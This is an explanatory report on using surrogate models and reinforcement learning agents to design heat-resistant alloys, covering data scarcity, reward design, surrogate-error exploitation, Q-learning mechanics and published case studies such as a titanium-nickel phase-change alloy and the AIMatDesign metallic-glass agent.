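Quantum-mechanical simulation needs no measurements of the alloy. The usual method, density functional theory, calculates the energy of a block of atoms by solving approximate equations for its electrons. Researchers can use small changes in that energy to work out how stiff the crystal is, which phase is more stable, or how easily dislocations should move. The rhenium calculations for tungsten used this kind of simulation.

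These calculations can take a lot of computing time. *Machine Learning for High-entropy Alloys* (Liu, Zhang and Pei, 2022) cites a simulation of how atoms arrange themselves in a 250-atom block of copper and zinc. It required calculating 600,000 separate energies, which can easily take a million core-hours. A cluster with 1,000 processor cores would need six weeks to do this for a single two-metal alloy.

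Refractory mixtures require no less computation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers build AI model database to find new alloys* describes a dataset for niobium, tantalum and vanadium that took more than a year to generate on two of the largest US supercomputers. Massimiliano Lupo Pasini, the data scientist who led the work, said designing new refractory high-entropy alloys would require six elements, and that the calculated data alone would not be enough.

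Density functional theory simulations are most trustworthy for small, perfect blocks of crystal at absolute zero, but real parts fail at boundaries, pores and impurities that those blocks leave out. The simulations are therefore better suited to filling gaps in a thermodynamic database, training a surrogate model, or checking a few final candidates than to running in each of an agent's practice rounds.

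Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of surrogate. The first approximates the forces between atoms, so it can replace the quantum calculation in larger simulations and yield many different properties. It has to be very accurate, because one unphysical force can ruin a whole simulation. The other predicts a bulk property, such as strength, directly from descriptors. It tolerates more error and gives an answer almost immediately, but each new property needs its own measurements.

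### Predicting ductility and oxidation

*Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (Mahata and Beaver, June 2026) shows how much a bulk-property surrogate can do with little data. The researchers wanted to predict whether a tungsten alloy would bend or snap at room temperature, and collected usable test results for 87 alloys. Some laboratories had pulled their samples and others had squeezed them, and a metal tolerates more strain when squeezed. The researchers therefore called an alloy ductile if it stretched by at least 5% before failing or, where only compression data existed, shortened by at least 10%. By that rule, 40 alloys were ductile and 47 were brittle.

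The researchers calculated 15 descriptors, dropped three that duplicated others, and compared three kinds of classifier. They divided the alloys into ten groups, held out one group at a time for testing, and tuned and trained each classifier on the rest. A support vector machine scored highest, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on ductile and brittle alloys) of 0.84. The other two scored just above 0.80, and random guessing would score 0.50. Because there were so few alloys, the scores varied by 0.1 or more between groups, so the ranking of the three classifiers is unreliable.

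The winning classifier got 14 alloys wrong, and most of these lay close to its dividing line, so closeness to the line is a sign that a classification may be wrong. Changing the arbitrary cutoff for compression had little effect on balanced accuracy, which stayed between 0.79 and 0.84 for cutoffs from 5 to 15%.

According to the model, titanium, nickel and cobalt make tungsten alloys more likely to bend, while chromium and hafnium make them more likely to snap. The effect of chromium is a drawback for aerospace, because chromium is the refractory metal that helps most against oxidation.

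Mahata and Beaver then ran 168 quantum-mechanical calculations on six alloys, five that the model classified as ductile and one it classified as brittle. The results only partly agreed with the model, though they describe the agreement as broad. The alloy with the highest ductility score had the lowest resistance to shear, as expected. But the alloy with the second-highest score was the stiffest and hardest of the six, and the one classified as brittle passed the usual elastic test for ductility. The study includes no new mechanical tests, so the predictions for these six alloys remain unresolved.

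Oxidation is harder to predict from the metal alone, because protection depends on the oxides that grow on its surface. Bejjipurapu, Strachan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning descriptors for predicting the high temperature oxidation*, therefore calculate the oxides first. Their program calculates a stack of layers, from bare metal to fully oxidized surface, and finds the first layer with more than 30% oxide by volume. At about that fraction, scattered oxide particles can join into a continuous barrier.

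The program then describes that layer with 11 numbers. They include:

- whether the layer contains an oxide of aluminum, chromium or silicon that can form a protective coat
- how much the oxide swells compared with the metal it replaces
- whether the oxide mixture melts below 1,000 °C
- how readily the oxide evaporates

A Gaussian process, a surrogate model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, uses these numbers to predict how much weight an alloy will gain after 24 hours in air at 1,000 °C. Its predictions for test alloys were off by an average of 5.78 mg/cm². The measured values span three orders of magnitude, so the model can separate a very bad alloy from a decent one. But the same group later set a target of less than 1 mg/cm² for a good alloy, so the model is unreliable for choosing between two good alloys, even though the worst alloys probably account for much of the average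 error.

### How little data there is

The data behind that oxidation model came from 68 publications and covered 145 compositions. Only 77 of those had test data at 900 to 1,000 °C, including pure metals and two-element alloys. Bejjipurapu and colleagues used the model to screen more than 5,100 four-element alloys, about 66 for each of the 77 compositions it was trained on.

Strength is better covered, though mostly at room temperature. *Composition based machine learning to predict phases & strength* (2025) describes a widely used collection of 122 refractory high-entropy and related alloys from papers published between 2010 and early 2018. The collection has 320 entries, counting the same alloy separately after different treatments. The study used the 118 entries with aluminum and modeled only their strength at room temperature. *High-Throughput Exploration of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys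 for Strength and Plasticity* (2025) combined the collection with a second one and with newer papers to predict strength at different temperatures. But the strengths come from compression tests, and its model of plasticity applies only at room temperature.

Keeping only comparable tests can greatly shrink a large database. Deng and colleagues started with 11,403 records and kept the 837, about 7%, that had complete measurements on cast alloys tested near room temperature. That was sensible for their purpose, but Zhuang and Rielli need data on printed alloys at high temperatures, and the same filter would remove all of it.

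None of these collections was built to record printability, and data on cast alloys cannot simply be applied to printed ones, which freeze much faster. The method PSI describes for designing printed alloys combines thermodynamic simulations with predictive models. An agent could likewise start with calculated indicators, such as the temperature range over which an alloy freezes, since a wide range encourages cracks. Real printability scores would have to come from alloys made on Rielli's printer.

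Measurements of the same alloy can also differ, which limits how exact a model trained on them can be. In a follow-up search, Bejjipurapu, Karumuri and colleagues (*Active Learning Discovery of High Temperature Oxidation Resistant Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloys*, 2025) report that a niobium-titanium alloy gained more than 90 mg/cm² in a day at 1,000 °C. When they weighed a sample of the same nominal composition continuously, the gain leveled off near 70 mg/cm².

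Scarce data make predictions least reliable for alloys far from those measured. For example, if measured strength rises steadily as tungsten content increases from 0 to 20%, a straight line and a curve that peaks at 30% can both fit the data equally well. They predict similar strengths at 10% tungsten, but at 50% the line predicts that adding tungsten still increases strength, while the curve predicts that it reduces strength.

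Shargh and colleagues showed this with their phase model. They retrained it on alloys without titanium, then tested it on alloys with titanium. The model did poorly, although it had done very well on its original test and the thermodynamic software that supplied the answers had not changed. An agent can choose from hundreds of millions of five-metal recipes, so most of those it tries will be some distance from any measured alloy.

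One defense is to keep the search within the range of the training data. Mahata and Beaver kept only candidates for which every descriptor fell between its lowest and highest values in their training set. This can still admit unfamiliar alloys, because a candidate can have an ordinary value for each descriptor but combine those values in a way that no measured alloy does. The six alloys they chose for quantum-mechanical checks differed from the most similar measured alloys in 4 to 17% of their atoms.

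### One recipe, two strengths

More data on compositions would still leave a gap, because an alloy's strength also depends on how it is heated. Monash University's *Engineers create world-first ‘super alloy’* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which an alloy of titanium, hafnium, tantalum, niobium and zirconium became about twice as strong when the researchers heated it more slowly and at a lower temperature than usual. Its yield strength in compression passed 2 gigapascals (2,000 MPa), and it could still bend.

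Nield (2026) reports in *World-First 'Super Alloy' Could Transform The Way Metals Are Made* that the team briefly melted the metal, then held it at 550 °C. It was strongest after about 32 hours. During that time, the atoms formed three interlocking crystal structures with no gaps or defects where they met. A few of the structures' features are nanometers in size.

Steels differ so widely in strength that Monash's other claim, that the alloy is twice as strong as steel, means little. The comparison that matters here is between the same alloy made by the usual process and by slow heating. If the usual process gives about 1,000 MPa and slow heating gives 2,000 MPa, a model that receives only the composition must predict one strength for both. Its best compromise is 1,500 MPa, which is wrong by 500 MPa in each case, and measuring more alloys would not remove that error.

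The extra strength may be of little use in an engine. The alloy was strongest after 32 hours at 550 °C, and heating it longer weakened it. At 1,000 °C, the atoms would move far faster and the fine structure would probably coarsen.

A scoring program could also take process settings as inputs, such as laser power, scanning speed, and the temperature and length of each heat treatment. But each added input multiplies the number of tests needed, and data are already scarce. The alternative is to keep the process constant. Deng and colleagues left processing out of their model and used only cast alloys, which is reasonable as long as the predictions aren't applied to metal made another way. Zhuang and Rielli could do the same by printing and heating every sample alike, but they would then miss any alloy that needs different treatment to perform well.

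### From several predictions to one reward

Once the program has its predictions, it must put them on a common scale. Designers might give a yield strength of 100 MPa at 1,000 °C a score of 0 and 600 MPa a score of 1, so that 550 MPa earns 0.9. The obvious way to combine the scores $s_i$ is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\,s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Consider three imaginary alloys. Alloy A is strong but oxidizes badly, B is weaker but lasts longer in air, and C lies between them.

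| Alloy | Strength | Oxidation resistance | Reward at equal weights | Reward at weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

B ranks higher at equal weights, but A ranks higher if strength counts for 70%. They tie when strength has a weight of 4/7, or about 57%, so a modest change in the weights can lead the agent to a different family of alloys.

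The scale acts as a second set of weights. If the designers had given the full score to 1,100 MPa instead of 600, A's strength score would have dropped from 0.9 to 0.45 and B's from 0.6 to 0.3. With equal weights, B would then have beaten A by a much wider margin.

Alloy C is stronger than B and resists oxidation better than A, so an engineer might well want it. But it never gets the highest score, because no choice of weights in a weighted sum can rank a compromise first if it falls below the straight line between two more extreme alloys on a plot of the two properties.

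A weighted sum also lets one very good score make up for a fatal flaw. An alloy that crumbles in air is useless however strong it is, so some criteria work better as hard limits. If the designers required an oxidation score of at least 0.5, only B would pass. Deng and colleagues set hard limits based on what a foundry can make. For example, each of their titanium alloys had to contain four to six elements, and no other element could make up more of the alloy than titanium.

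The team set soft limits on the alloy's properties. The program searched for strength, and lost points if the predicted density rose above 4.45 g/cm³ or the alloy stretched by less than 5%. After seven rounds of designing, casting and testing, the team had alloys that met both limits and had strengths above 1,000 MPa. Soft limits also suit a learning agent, because it can learn which direction to move in from a penalty that grows with the size of the miss, but not from a flat zero for every failure.

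The third option is to postpone the choice. A program can keep every alloy that no other alloy beats on all counts, which together form the Pareto set. It would keep A, B and C, and drop an alloy with scores of 0.5 and 0.6, because B is better on both. The engineers can then compare specific alloys before deciding how much strength matters. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent needs a single number after each action, so this method is better suited to choosing which alloys to print than to the practice rounds. With five criteria, the program may also keep a large share of the candidates.

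Leaving a property out of the reward also affects which alloys a search finds. The follow-up search by Bejjipurapu and colleagues chose alloys only for low weight gain in air. It started from 81 known alloys and tested 30 picks in six rounds. Two compositions gained less than 1 mg/cm² in a day at 1,000 °C. One is half chromium and 30% aluminum, the other is 40% aluminum, and each has only 5% molybdenum. The researchers propose them as bond coats, the layers that hold ceramic insulation onto an engine part, and checked their hardness and thermal expansion for that use. The result is good for a coating, but searching for oxidation resistance alone had led almost entirely away from the metals that carry loads in extreme heat.

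### How a search exploits the model's errors

Every surrogate overrates some alloys and underrates others. These errors roughly cancel in a random sample, but an agent looks for the highest score, and an alloy can score highly because it is good or because the surrogate overrates it.

Suppose 1,000 alloys all have a true strength of 500 MPa, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 MPa. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will average about 820 MPa, so the agent would report an ordinary alloy as a superb one. With ten candidates, the highest prediction would average about 650 MPa, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate larger. In practice, the model makes similar errors on similar alloys. This reduces the number of independent errors, but it also means that a whole family of alloys can look good for the same wrong reason.

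Some errors come from what the reward measures. Weight gain is often used to measure oxidation damage, but it understates the damage when molybdenum oxide evaporates. In the oxidation search, one sample with 35% molybdenum gained about 60 mg/cm², then began to lose weight, and broke into pieces. A program that used only the final weight would score such an alloy too highly, and an agent that had discovered those high scores would keep proposing similar alloys.

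The standard remedy is to subtract something for doubt:

$$R_{\text{cautious}} = \mu - \kappa\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the search is. When $\kappa$ is 1, an alloy with a predicted score of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.30 gets 0.50. An alloy with a lower predicted score of 0.65 but an uncertainty of only 0.05 gets 0.60, so it ranks higher.

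Penalizing uncertain predictions works only if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Shargh and colleagues did not trust their network's estimates for titanium alloys until it had trained on some, so for the first three rounds they ignored those estimates and chose a varied set of alloys. The penalty is therefore least reliable for the agent's candidates that are furthest from measured alloys. It is sensible to also limit how far from measured alloys a candidate may be.

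After those first rounds, Shargh and colleagues compared two ways of picking the next 500 titanium alloys from those the network predicted to be body-centered cubic. The predictions with the least uncertainty were right about 90% of the time, while accuracy for the most uncertain ones settled near 60%. But picking the least uncertain predictions kept selecting alloys that the network could already classify well. With that method, the network continued to identify only about 30% of the body-centered cubic alloys among the titanium alloys still left. With the other method, that share rose each round.

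The selection rule in the oxidation search scored alloys higher when their predictions were more uncertain, which led to poor results at first. The alloys in the first batch gained more than 30 mg/cm², far above the target. By the later rounds, the predictions for the two best alloys closely matched the measurements.

Zhuang and Rielli would be safer using a strong penalty for uncertainty in the practice rounds, where no measurement can correct the model. It would make sense to include a few alloys with uncertain predictions in each batch they print, since measuring those will correct the model the most.

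## How the agent learns to choose a composition

The scoring program can rate any alloy, and in the proposed loop the agent chooses which of the hundreds of millions of possible compositions to send it. Zhuang and Rielli have not published their algorithm, so the best guide is what other groups have done with similar problems.

There is little evidence to draw on. Gupta, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* that work on high-entropy materials uses reinforcement learning much less than supervised learning or Bayesian optimization. In supervised learning, a model learns from labeled examples, while Bayesian optimization picks the next experiment from a surrogate model's prediction and its uncertainty.

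### Alloy design as a game

In the simplest version of the game, the state is the composition so far, and an action sets the share of the next element. The reward is the change in the alloy's predicted quality. An episode, or one complete game, ends when the shares add up to 100%.

Suppose the agent has five metals to add in a fixed order, and a scoring program rates each mixture from 0 to 1. With invented scores, one episode could go like this:

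| Action | Composition so far | Predicted quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 40% niobium | Nb40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Add 25% molybdenum | Nb40Mo25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Add 15% titanium | Nb40Mo25Ti15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Add 10% tantalum | Nb40Mo25Ti15Ta10 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Add 10% tungsten | Nb40Mo25Ti15Ta10W10 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The agent has no choice in the last move, because only 10% is left. The rewards add up to 0.65, the score of the finished alloy. This works for any sequence of moves, because the intermediate scores cancel out:

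$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)\right] = f(s_T)-f(s_0)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the predicted quality of state $s$, and $T$ is the number of moves. The agent gets feedback after every move, but its total reward depends only on the final alloy. In the example, adding tantalum lowers the score but may allow the tungsten to raise it. An agent that looked only at the next reward would avoid the tantalum.

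An unfinished recipe, such as 40% niobium with the rest undecided, is hard to score because it doesn't yet describe an alloy. The program can scale the metals chosen so far to total 100%, so 40% niobium and 25% molybdenum become roughly 62% and 38%. Alternatively, the agent can start from a complete material and swap one element for another, which keeps the total at 100%.

*Designing Composites with Target Effective Young's Modulus using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with the stiffness of composite materials, gives a reason for breaking the design into moves: a designer cannot tell which change to make from the distance between a material's current properties and the desired ones. An agent that learns move by move also does not need an existing set of good designs to copy.

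The order of the moves is artificial, though, because an alloy of niobium and molybdenum is the same whichever metal the agent picks first. Processing steps do have a real order, since a laboratory prints a part before heat-treating it. *Compositional design of multicomponent alloys using reinforcement learning*, the 2024 paper on phase-change alloys, points out that its method would apply directly to such steps. Gupta and colleagues sketch a version for laser powder bed fusion in which the agent adjusts the laser power or scanning speed, then observes the metal's porosity and strength. They offer it as an illustration, not a validated method.

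Mathematicians call this kind of game a Markov decision process, in which the outcome of a move depends only on the current state and the move itself, not on earlier moves. A program that scores composition alone meets this condition. If the score also depends on how a laboratory heated the metal, the state has to include the heating.

### Learning the value of a move

Q-learning is a standard way to work out which moves lead to good alloys later. The agent keeps a table with one number, the Q value, for each combination of state and action. This is its estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action and then makes the best moves it knows. After each move, the agent corrects the entry:

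$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, and the "max" term is the highest Q value among the moves available in that state. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

Take the molybdenum move in the example, which earned a reward of 0.10. Suppose its old Q value was 0.20, the best next move has a Q value of 0.50, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The new estimate is $0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.55$, and the agent moves halfway toward it:

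$$Q = 0.20 + 0.5\,(0.55 - 0.20) = 0.375$$

The reward was small, but the Q value nearly doubled because the move led to a state from which the agent expects high future rewards. If the agent repeats the move and nothing else has changed, the value rises to about 0.46, because each repeat closes half of the remaining gap to 0.55. After the last move of an episode there is no next state, so the agent uses the reward alone.

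Discounting later rewards makes sense when sooner is better. In alloy design, it doesn't matter which move improved the alloy, and discounting can make the agent favor a worse one. For example, two moves with rewards of 0.40 and 0.10 lead to a quality of 0.50, while rewards of 0.05 and 0.47 lead to 0.52. With a discount of 0.9, the first pair adds up to 0.49 and the second to about 0.47, so the agent prefers the first. In short episodes, designers can avoid this by setting the discount to 1.

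A table works only for small games. If each metal's share can range from 0% to 100%, a table for five metals in steps of 5% needs 12,649 entries. In steps of 1%, it needs about 4.8 million entries for five metals and about 380 billion for all nine metals in groups 4 to 6. A table also treats every entry separately, so a good result with 25% molybdenum has no effect on the estimate for 26%.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

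A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state and predicts the Q value of each possible action. In 2015, such an agent learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. According to Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Materials Informatics*, that success led researchers to try the method on alloys, where the number of possible compositions also grows too fast for simpler searches.

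Training adjusts the network's constants, written together as $\theta$, to shrink the difference between its old prediction and the new estimate:

$$L(\theta) = \left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right]^2$$

Each adjustment also changes the network's predictions for similar alloys, so training on an alloy with 25% molybdenum can improve the prediction for one with 26%. But the same adjustment can worsen predictions for alloys that behave differently. The "max" term in the target also comes from the network's own predictions, so an error in one prediction can spread to others.

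*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Inorganic Materials Design* (2022) describes an agent that builds chemical compounds step by step, each time picking an element and the number that follows it in the formula. A program converts the compound, even if unfinished, into 145 descriptors, which a neural network uses to predict the Q value of a proposed step.

An agent that always chose the highest Q value would keep repeating whatever worked first. The usual remedy, described in MathWorks' software manual *DQN agents*, is to make a random move with a small probability $\epsilon$ and the best-known move the rest of the time. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, an agent has a 35% chance of making no random moves in ten. Designers often start with a much higher $\epsilon$ and lower it as the agent learns.

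The agent also stores each move as a record of the state, action, reward and next state, and trains on random samples of these records. Consecutive moves involve nearly the same alloy, so training on them in order would bias the network toward whichever alloy the agent was working on. Random samples mix old moves with new ones, and the agent can learn from the same move several times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Inorganic Materials Design*, the agent generated 100 compounds in each round, added them to the store and trained on 100 random samples from it.

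A deep Q-network chooses from a fixed list of actions, so its designers have to decide how finely to divide each element's share of the alloy. Other algorithms avoid this by training a separate network, called the actor, that outputs the change in composition directly.

### A titanium-nickel alloy from an agent

The closest published precedent for Zhuang and Rielli's loop is the 2024 phase-change work by Yuehui Xian and colleagues. The team studied titanium-nickel alloys that switch from one solid crystal structure to another as they warm, absorbing heat, and switch back as they cool, releasing it. They wanted to maximize this heat, called the transformation enthalpy, by adding elements such as copper, hafnium and zirconium. They had more than 200 million candidates to choose from and measurements for only 112 alloys to start with.

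The method ran an inner loop on a computer and an outer loop in the laboratory. Lookman and colleagues explain that in the inner loop, the agent started from a single component, replaced part of it with another, and continued until it had considered every available element. A surrogate model fitted to the measured alloys predicted the enthalpy before and after each move, and the difference between the two predictions was the reward. A neural network estimated the Q values.

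Once the agent's choices had stopped changing, the researchers made and measured the alloys it suggested. They added the results to their data, refitted the surrogate, and trained the agent on it again.

The reward could also take uncertainty into account. *Compositional design of multicomponent alloys using reinforcement learning* reports that training became more efficient when the reward was the expected improvement, the average amount by which an alloy would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

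$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; y(x) - y_{\text{best}}\right)\right]$$

Here $y(x)$ is the uncertain result for alloy $x$, and $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best result so far. Suppose the best alloy measured so far releases 35 joules per gram. A candidate that will certainly release 36 has an expected improvement of 1. A candidate equally likely to release 28 or 40 averages only 34, but its expected improvement is 2.5, so its reward is higher.

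This favors uncertain alloys, the opposite of a cautious score, so it suits a search in which a laboratory soon measures the agent's picks.

Xian's team also pretrained the agent on existing experimental results. According to Lookman and colleagues, the pretrained agent visited compositions with high predicted enthalpy more often than an agent without pretraining. This shows that it learned faster which compositions the surrogate model scores highly, but because the comparison uses predictions, it doesn't show that the agent found better alloys. As experimental results came in, the agent's proposals moved away from the original 112 compositions, even though pretraining could have tied it to familiar alloys.

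The best alloy was Ti27.2Ni47Hf13.8Zr12, which contains no copper, although copper was an option. The original paper gives its transformation enthalpy as −37.1 joules per gram, or −39.0 after further calibration. The minus sign means that the alloy releases heat, and each gram releases about enough to warm a gram of water by 9 °C. Lookman and colleagues print the value as −37.1 J/K, which looks like a slip because joules per kelvin is a unit of heat capacity or entropy. They describe the enthalpy as one of the highest in this class of alloys, while the original paper describes it as the highest among titanium-nickel alloys.

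This is a phase-change alloy, not a heat-resistant structural one, and the team optimized a single property that a calorimeter can measure quickly on a small sample. But Zhuang and Rielli must balance several criteria, and creep tests can take months.

### Adding expert knowledge

In *AIMATDESIGN*, Yu, Bian and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate agent to look for bulk metallic glasses. A metallic glass is an alloy that solidifies without forming crystals. Most can be made only as thin ribbons, which cool very quickly, but bulk metallic glasses can be made in thicker pieces.

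The team had 6,864 alloys with known classes: 3,675 ribbon glasses, 1,756 crystalline alloys and 1,433 bulk glasses. It had far fewer measurements of their properties, with 334 for yield strength and 296 for elongation. One surrogate model estimated the chance that a composition would form a bulk glass, and another predicted seven properties.

Each episode started from a random composition built around a chosen base metal. The agent then added or removed amounts of different elements, for up to 128 moves. It lost points for impossible recipes, such as those with a negative share of an element, and gained points for compositions that were more likely to form a glass and had better predicted properties. If it reached a new alloy that met every target, it received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. If the alloy met the targets but was already in the database, the reward shrank each time the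 agent returned to it.

Yu and colleagues added a store of moves between real alloys to this basic design. The difference between any two compositions in the database is a move the agent could make. For example, going from Zr65Cu15Al10Ni10 to Zr63Cu15Al10Ni10Fe2 means replacing 2% zirconium with 2% iron. Each pair of alloys gives two moves, one in each direction, so $n$ alloys give $n(n-1)$ moves, or 9,900 moves from 100 alloys. The agent trained on more of these moves when it was doing poorly. They gave it useful examples early on, but they add no information about metal beyond the original measurements.

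When the surrogate's predictions varied too much between similar alloys, or when the agent's Q values stopped tracking the rewards, a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose one to three extra descriptors and the program retrained the surrogate. In one case, this raised the correlation between rewards and Q values from 0.40 to 0.84. The team also required the new surrogate to do better in tests on held-out data. This check matters because the agent's Q values could match the surrogate's predictions even if those predictions were wrong.

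During the last fifth of training, GPT-4o also rated promising compositions from −1 to 1 using a collection of expert knowledge, and its rating became part of the reward. The researchers wanted to supply facts missing from the data. In their example, metallurgists know that titanium makes zirconium-based glasses more ductile, but the surrogate had not learned this and predicted too little elongation for a zirconium alloy with a little titanium.

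Yu and colleagues compared their system with five standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They then removed the system's additions one at a time, using TD3, the best standard algorithm, as the baseline.

| Agent | Episodes that met all targets |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 38.6% |
| SAC | 40.9% |
| PPO | 41.9% |
| DDPG | 43.2% |
| TD3 | 45.3% |
| AIMatDesign, complete | 50.3% |
| Without the language model's ratings | 49.3% |
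| Without the moves between real alloys | 47.6% |
| Without the surrogate corrections | 45.8% |

Correcting the surrogate made the most difference. Removing the language model's ratings lowered performance by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. If each figure comes from the 1,000 episodes of one training run, random variation alone gives it a standard error of about 1.6 points. The losses from removing each addition separately add up to more than the total gain over TD3, so the additions' benefits seem to depend partly on one another. For example, the researchers suggest that the moves between real alloys help the agent learn quickly enough to benefit from the later corrections.

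These success rates also come from the surrogate models' predictions, not from tests on real alloys, and they depend heavily on the base metal. The average across 35 base metals was 54.8%. Gold, silver and zinc reached 100% or close to it. Tantalum, niobium and hafnium, which are all important in refractory alloys, did badly, and tantalum was among the worst. But the targets were for glasses, so a refractory metal that is a poor base for a glass could still be a good base for a structural alloy.

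The team cast and compressed a set of zirconium alloys at room temperature. It chose zirconium because that metal had the most data. In one series, iron gradually replaced zirconium:

| Iron | Predicted yield strength (MPa) | Measured yield strength (MPa) | Predicted elongation | Measured elongation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,486 | 1,493 | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 1,485 | 1,671 | 14.3% | 10.2% |
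| 4% | 1,535 | 1,722 | 15.5% | 5.8% |
| 6% | 1,647 | 1,731 | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| 8% | 1,713 | 1,760 | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 1,789 | 1,820 | 18.8% | 4.6% |

The strength predictions for these six alloys and two with tungsten were off by an average of 4.9%. Guessing the group's average strength for every alloy would have been off by about 7%, so the model improved on that guess by only about two percentage points. The 4.9% average excludes an alloy with 6% tungsten, which lost much of its strength and had almost no ductility. The researchers think it had partly crystallized.

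The elongation predictions were poor, even though the paper's abstract says the best alloy's results closely matched its predictions. On average, the model predicted more than twice the measured elongation. Predicted elongation also mostly rose with iron content, while measured elongation peaked at 2% iron and then fell sharply. An agent seeking higher elongation would keep adding iron past that point and make the alloy less ductile. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to defects and internal stresses in their cast plates, and to source papers that often leave out how the metal was made.

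It is also unclear what counted as success in the computer tests. The paper refers to the "top 80%" of each property, but its data table gives 80th-percentile values, including 1,843 MPa for yield strength. If 1,843 MPa was the yield strength target, none of the eight alloys reached it in either the predictions or the tests.

The experiment was a single pass from computer to laboratory. Yu and colleagues call it closed-loop validation, but they describe no retraining on the results. It also provides no evidence about alloys for extreme heat, because the glasses in the database start to soften at about 350 °C on average.

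### When the agent fails to learn

Even with a perfect surrogate, an agent can learn badly if its reward comes too late. An agent rewarded only for the finished alloy has to work out which of its moves contributed to the result. Suppose a Q-learning agent plays the five-move game with a table of Q values that starts at zero. The first success changes only the value of the last move. If the agent repeats the same moves, the second success also changes the value of the fourth move, and the value of the first move doesn't change until the fifth success.

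Discounting makes this worse in longer episodes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that comes 127 moves later counts for less than two millionths of its value.

Both Xian's and Yu's teams solved much of this problem by rewarding each change in predicted quality. But this requires a score for every intermediate composition, which only a computer can supply cheaply. In *Unlocking the black box beyond Bayesian global optimization for materials design*, Xian, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that trains on a surrogate and another that learns "on the fly" from direct feedback. According to the paper's supplement, the second agent needed 300 stored random moves before it could learn effectively.

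The agent makes one move for each of ten elements, so 300 moves produce about 30 complete alloys. In that test, neural networks trained on 501 measurements replaced laboratory experiments, so no bad alloys had to be made. Printing 30 random refractory alloys just to get an agent started would be expensive, which supports Zhuang and Rielli's decision to train theirs on predictions.

An agent can also settle too early on one family of alloys. Suppose its first move is to set the share of tungsten. An early episode with 20% tungsten produces a poor alloy because the later moves were random, while one without tungsten happens to produce a good alloy. The agent then rates leaving tungsten out as the best first move. In steps of 5% there are 21 possible shares, so an agent that makes one random move in ten will try 20% tungsten again only about once in 210 episodes. Even then, the later moves must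 be good for the agent to raise its estimate of 20% tungsten.

More random moves early in training reduce this risk, as do rewards for trying alloys whose properties are uncertain. Yu and colleagues' shrinking reward for known alloys has a similar effect, and their use of many base metals forces the agent to start in different places. Zhuang and Rielli want several candidates to print, but a trained agent will propose the same alloy every time if it always starts from the same state and takes only the moves it rates highest.

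Results can also vary from run to run, because the network starts with random constants and the agent makes random moves. Xian and colleagues ran each method 64 times for every number of elements they tested. Yu and colleagues give only one success rate for each method, with no range across runs, so algorithms with similar scores could rank differently if someone repeated the work.

Noisy rewards can stop an agent from learning. In *Crystal Design Amidst Noisy DFT Signals*, Govindarajan tried to train agents to find crystals with a particular band gap, an electronic property that matters in semiconductors. The agents learned when a machine-learning model supplied the rewards, but failed to settle on a strategy when the rewards came from quantum-mechanical calculations. Govindarajan suggests that noise in those calculations may be the cause.

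Rewards based on differences are especially sensitive to noise. If each quality score has an independent random error of 0.05, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.07, nearly as large as the 0.10 reward in the molybdenum example. The "max" term is also a problem because the highest of several uncertain Q values is usually an overestimate. TD3 counters this by training two Q networks and using the lower of their estimates.

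A surrogate predicts the same value for a given composition every time, which makes it easier for the agent to learn from even when the prediction is wrong. Stable training is therefore not evidence that the agent has found a good alloy. Zhuang and Rielli could train their agent several times from different random starts and prioritize compositions that keep appearing. This would filter out compositions that a run favored by chance, but it would not correct the surrogate's errors, since every run would learn from the same surrogate.

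## Whether reinforcement learning searches better than other methods

An agent is worth training only if it finds good alloys that a simpler search would miss, or finds them with fewer tests. That depends first on how many compositions there are. If a designer mixes $k$ elements in $n$ equal steps and allows any of them to be absent, the number of compositions is:

$$N = \binom{n+k-1}{k-1}$$

For five elements varied in steps of 5%, $n = 20$ and $k = 5$. The table's last column assumes that a surrogate model takes a thousandth of a second to evaluate each alloy on one processor.

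| Elements | Step | Compositions | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10,626 | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 1% | about 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| 10 | 1% | about 4.3 trillion | 135 years |

For five elements, a computer can score every composition and sort the list. At the same speed, it could score all 470 million five-metal recipes from the nine metals in groups 4 to 6 in about five and a half days. Searching the "thousands" of recipes in Zhuang and Rielli's article does not by itself require reinforcement learning. A complete list also always includes the composition on the grid with the model's highest score, which an agent might miss.

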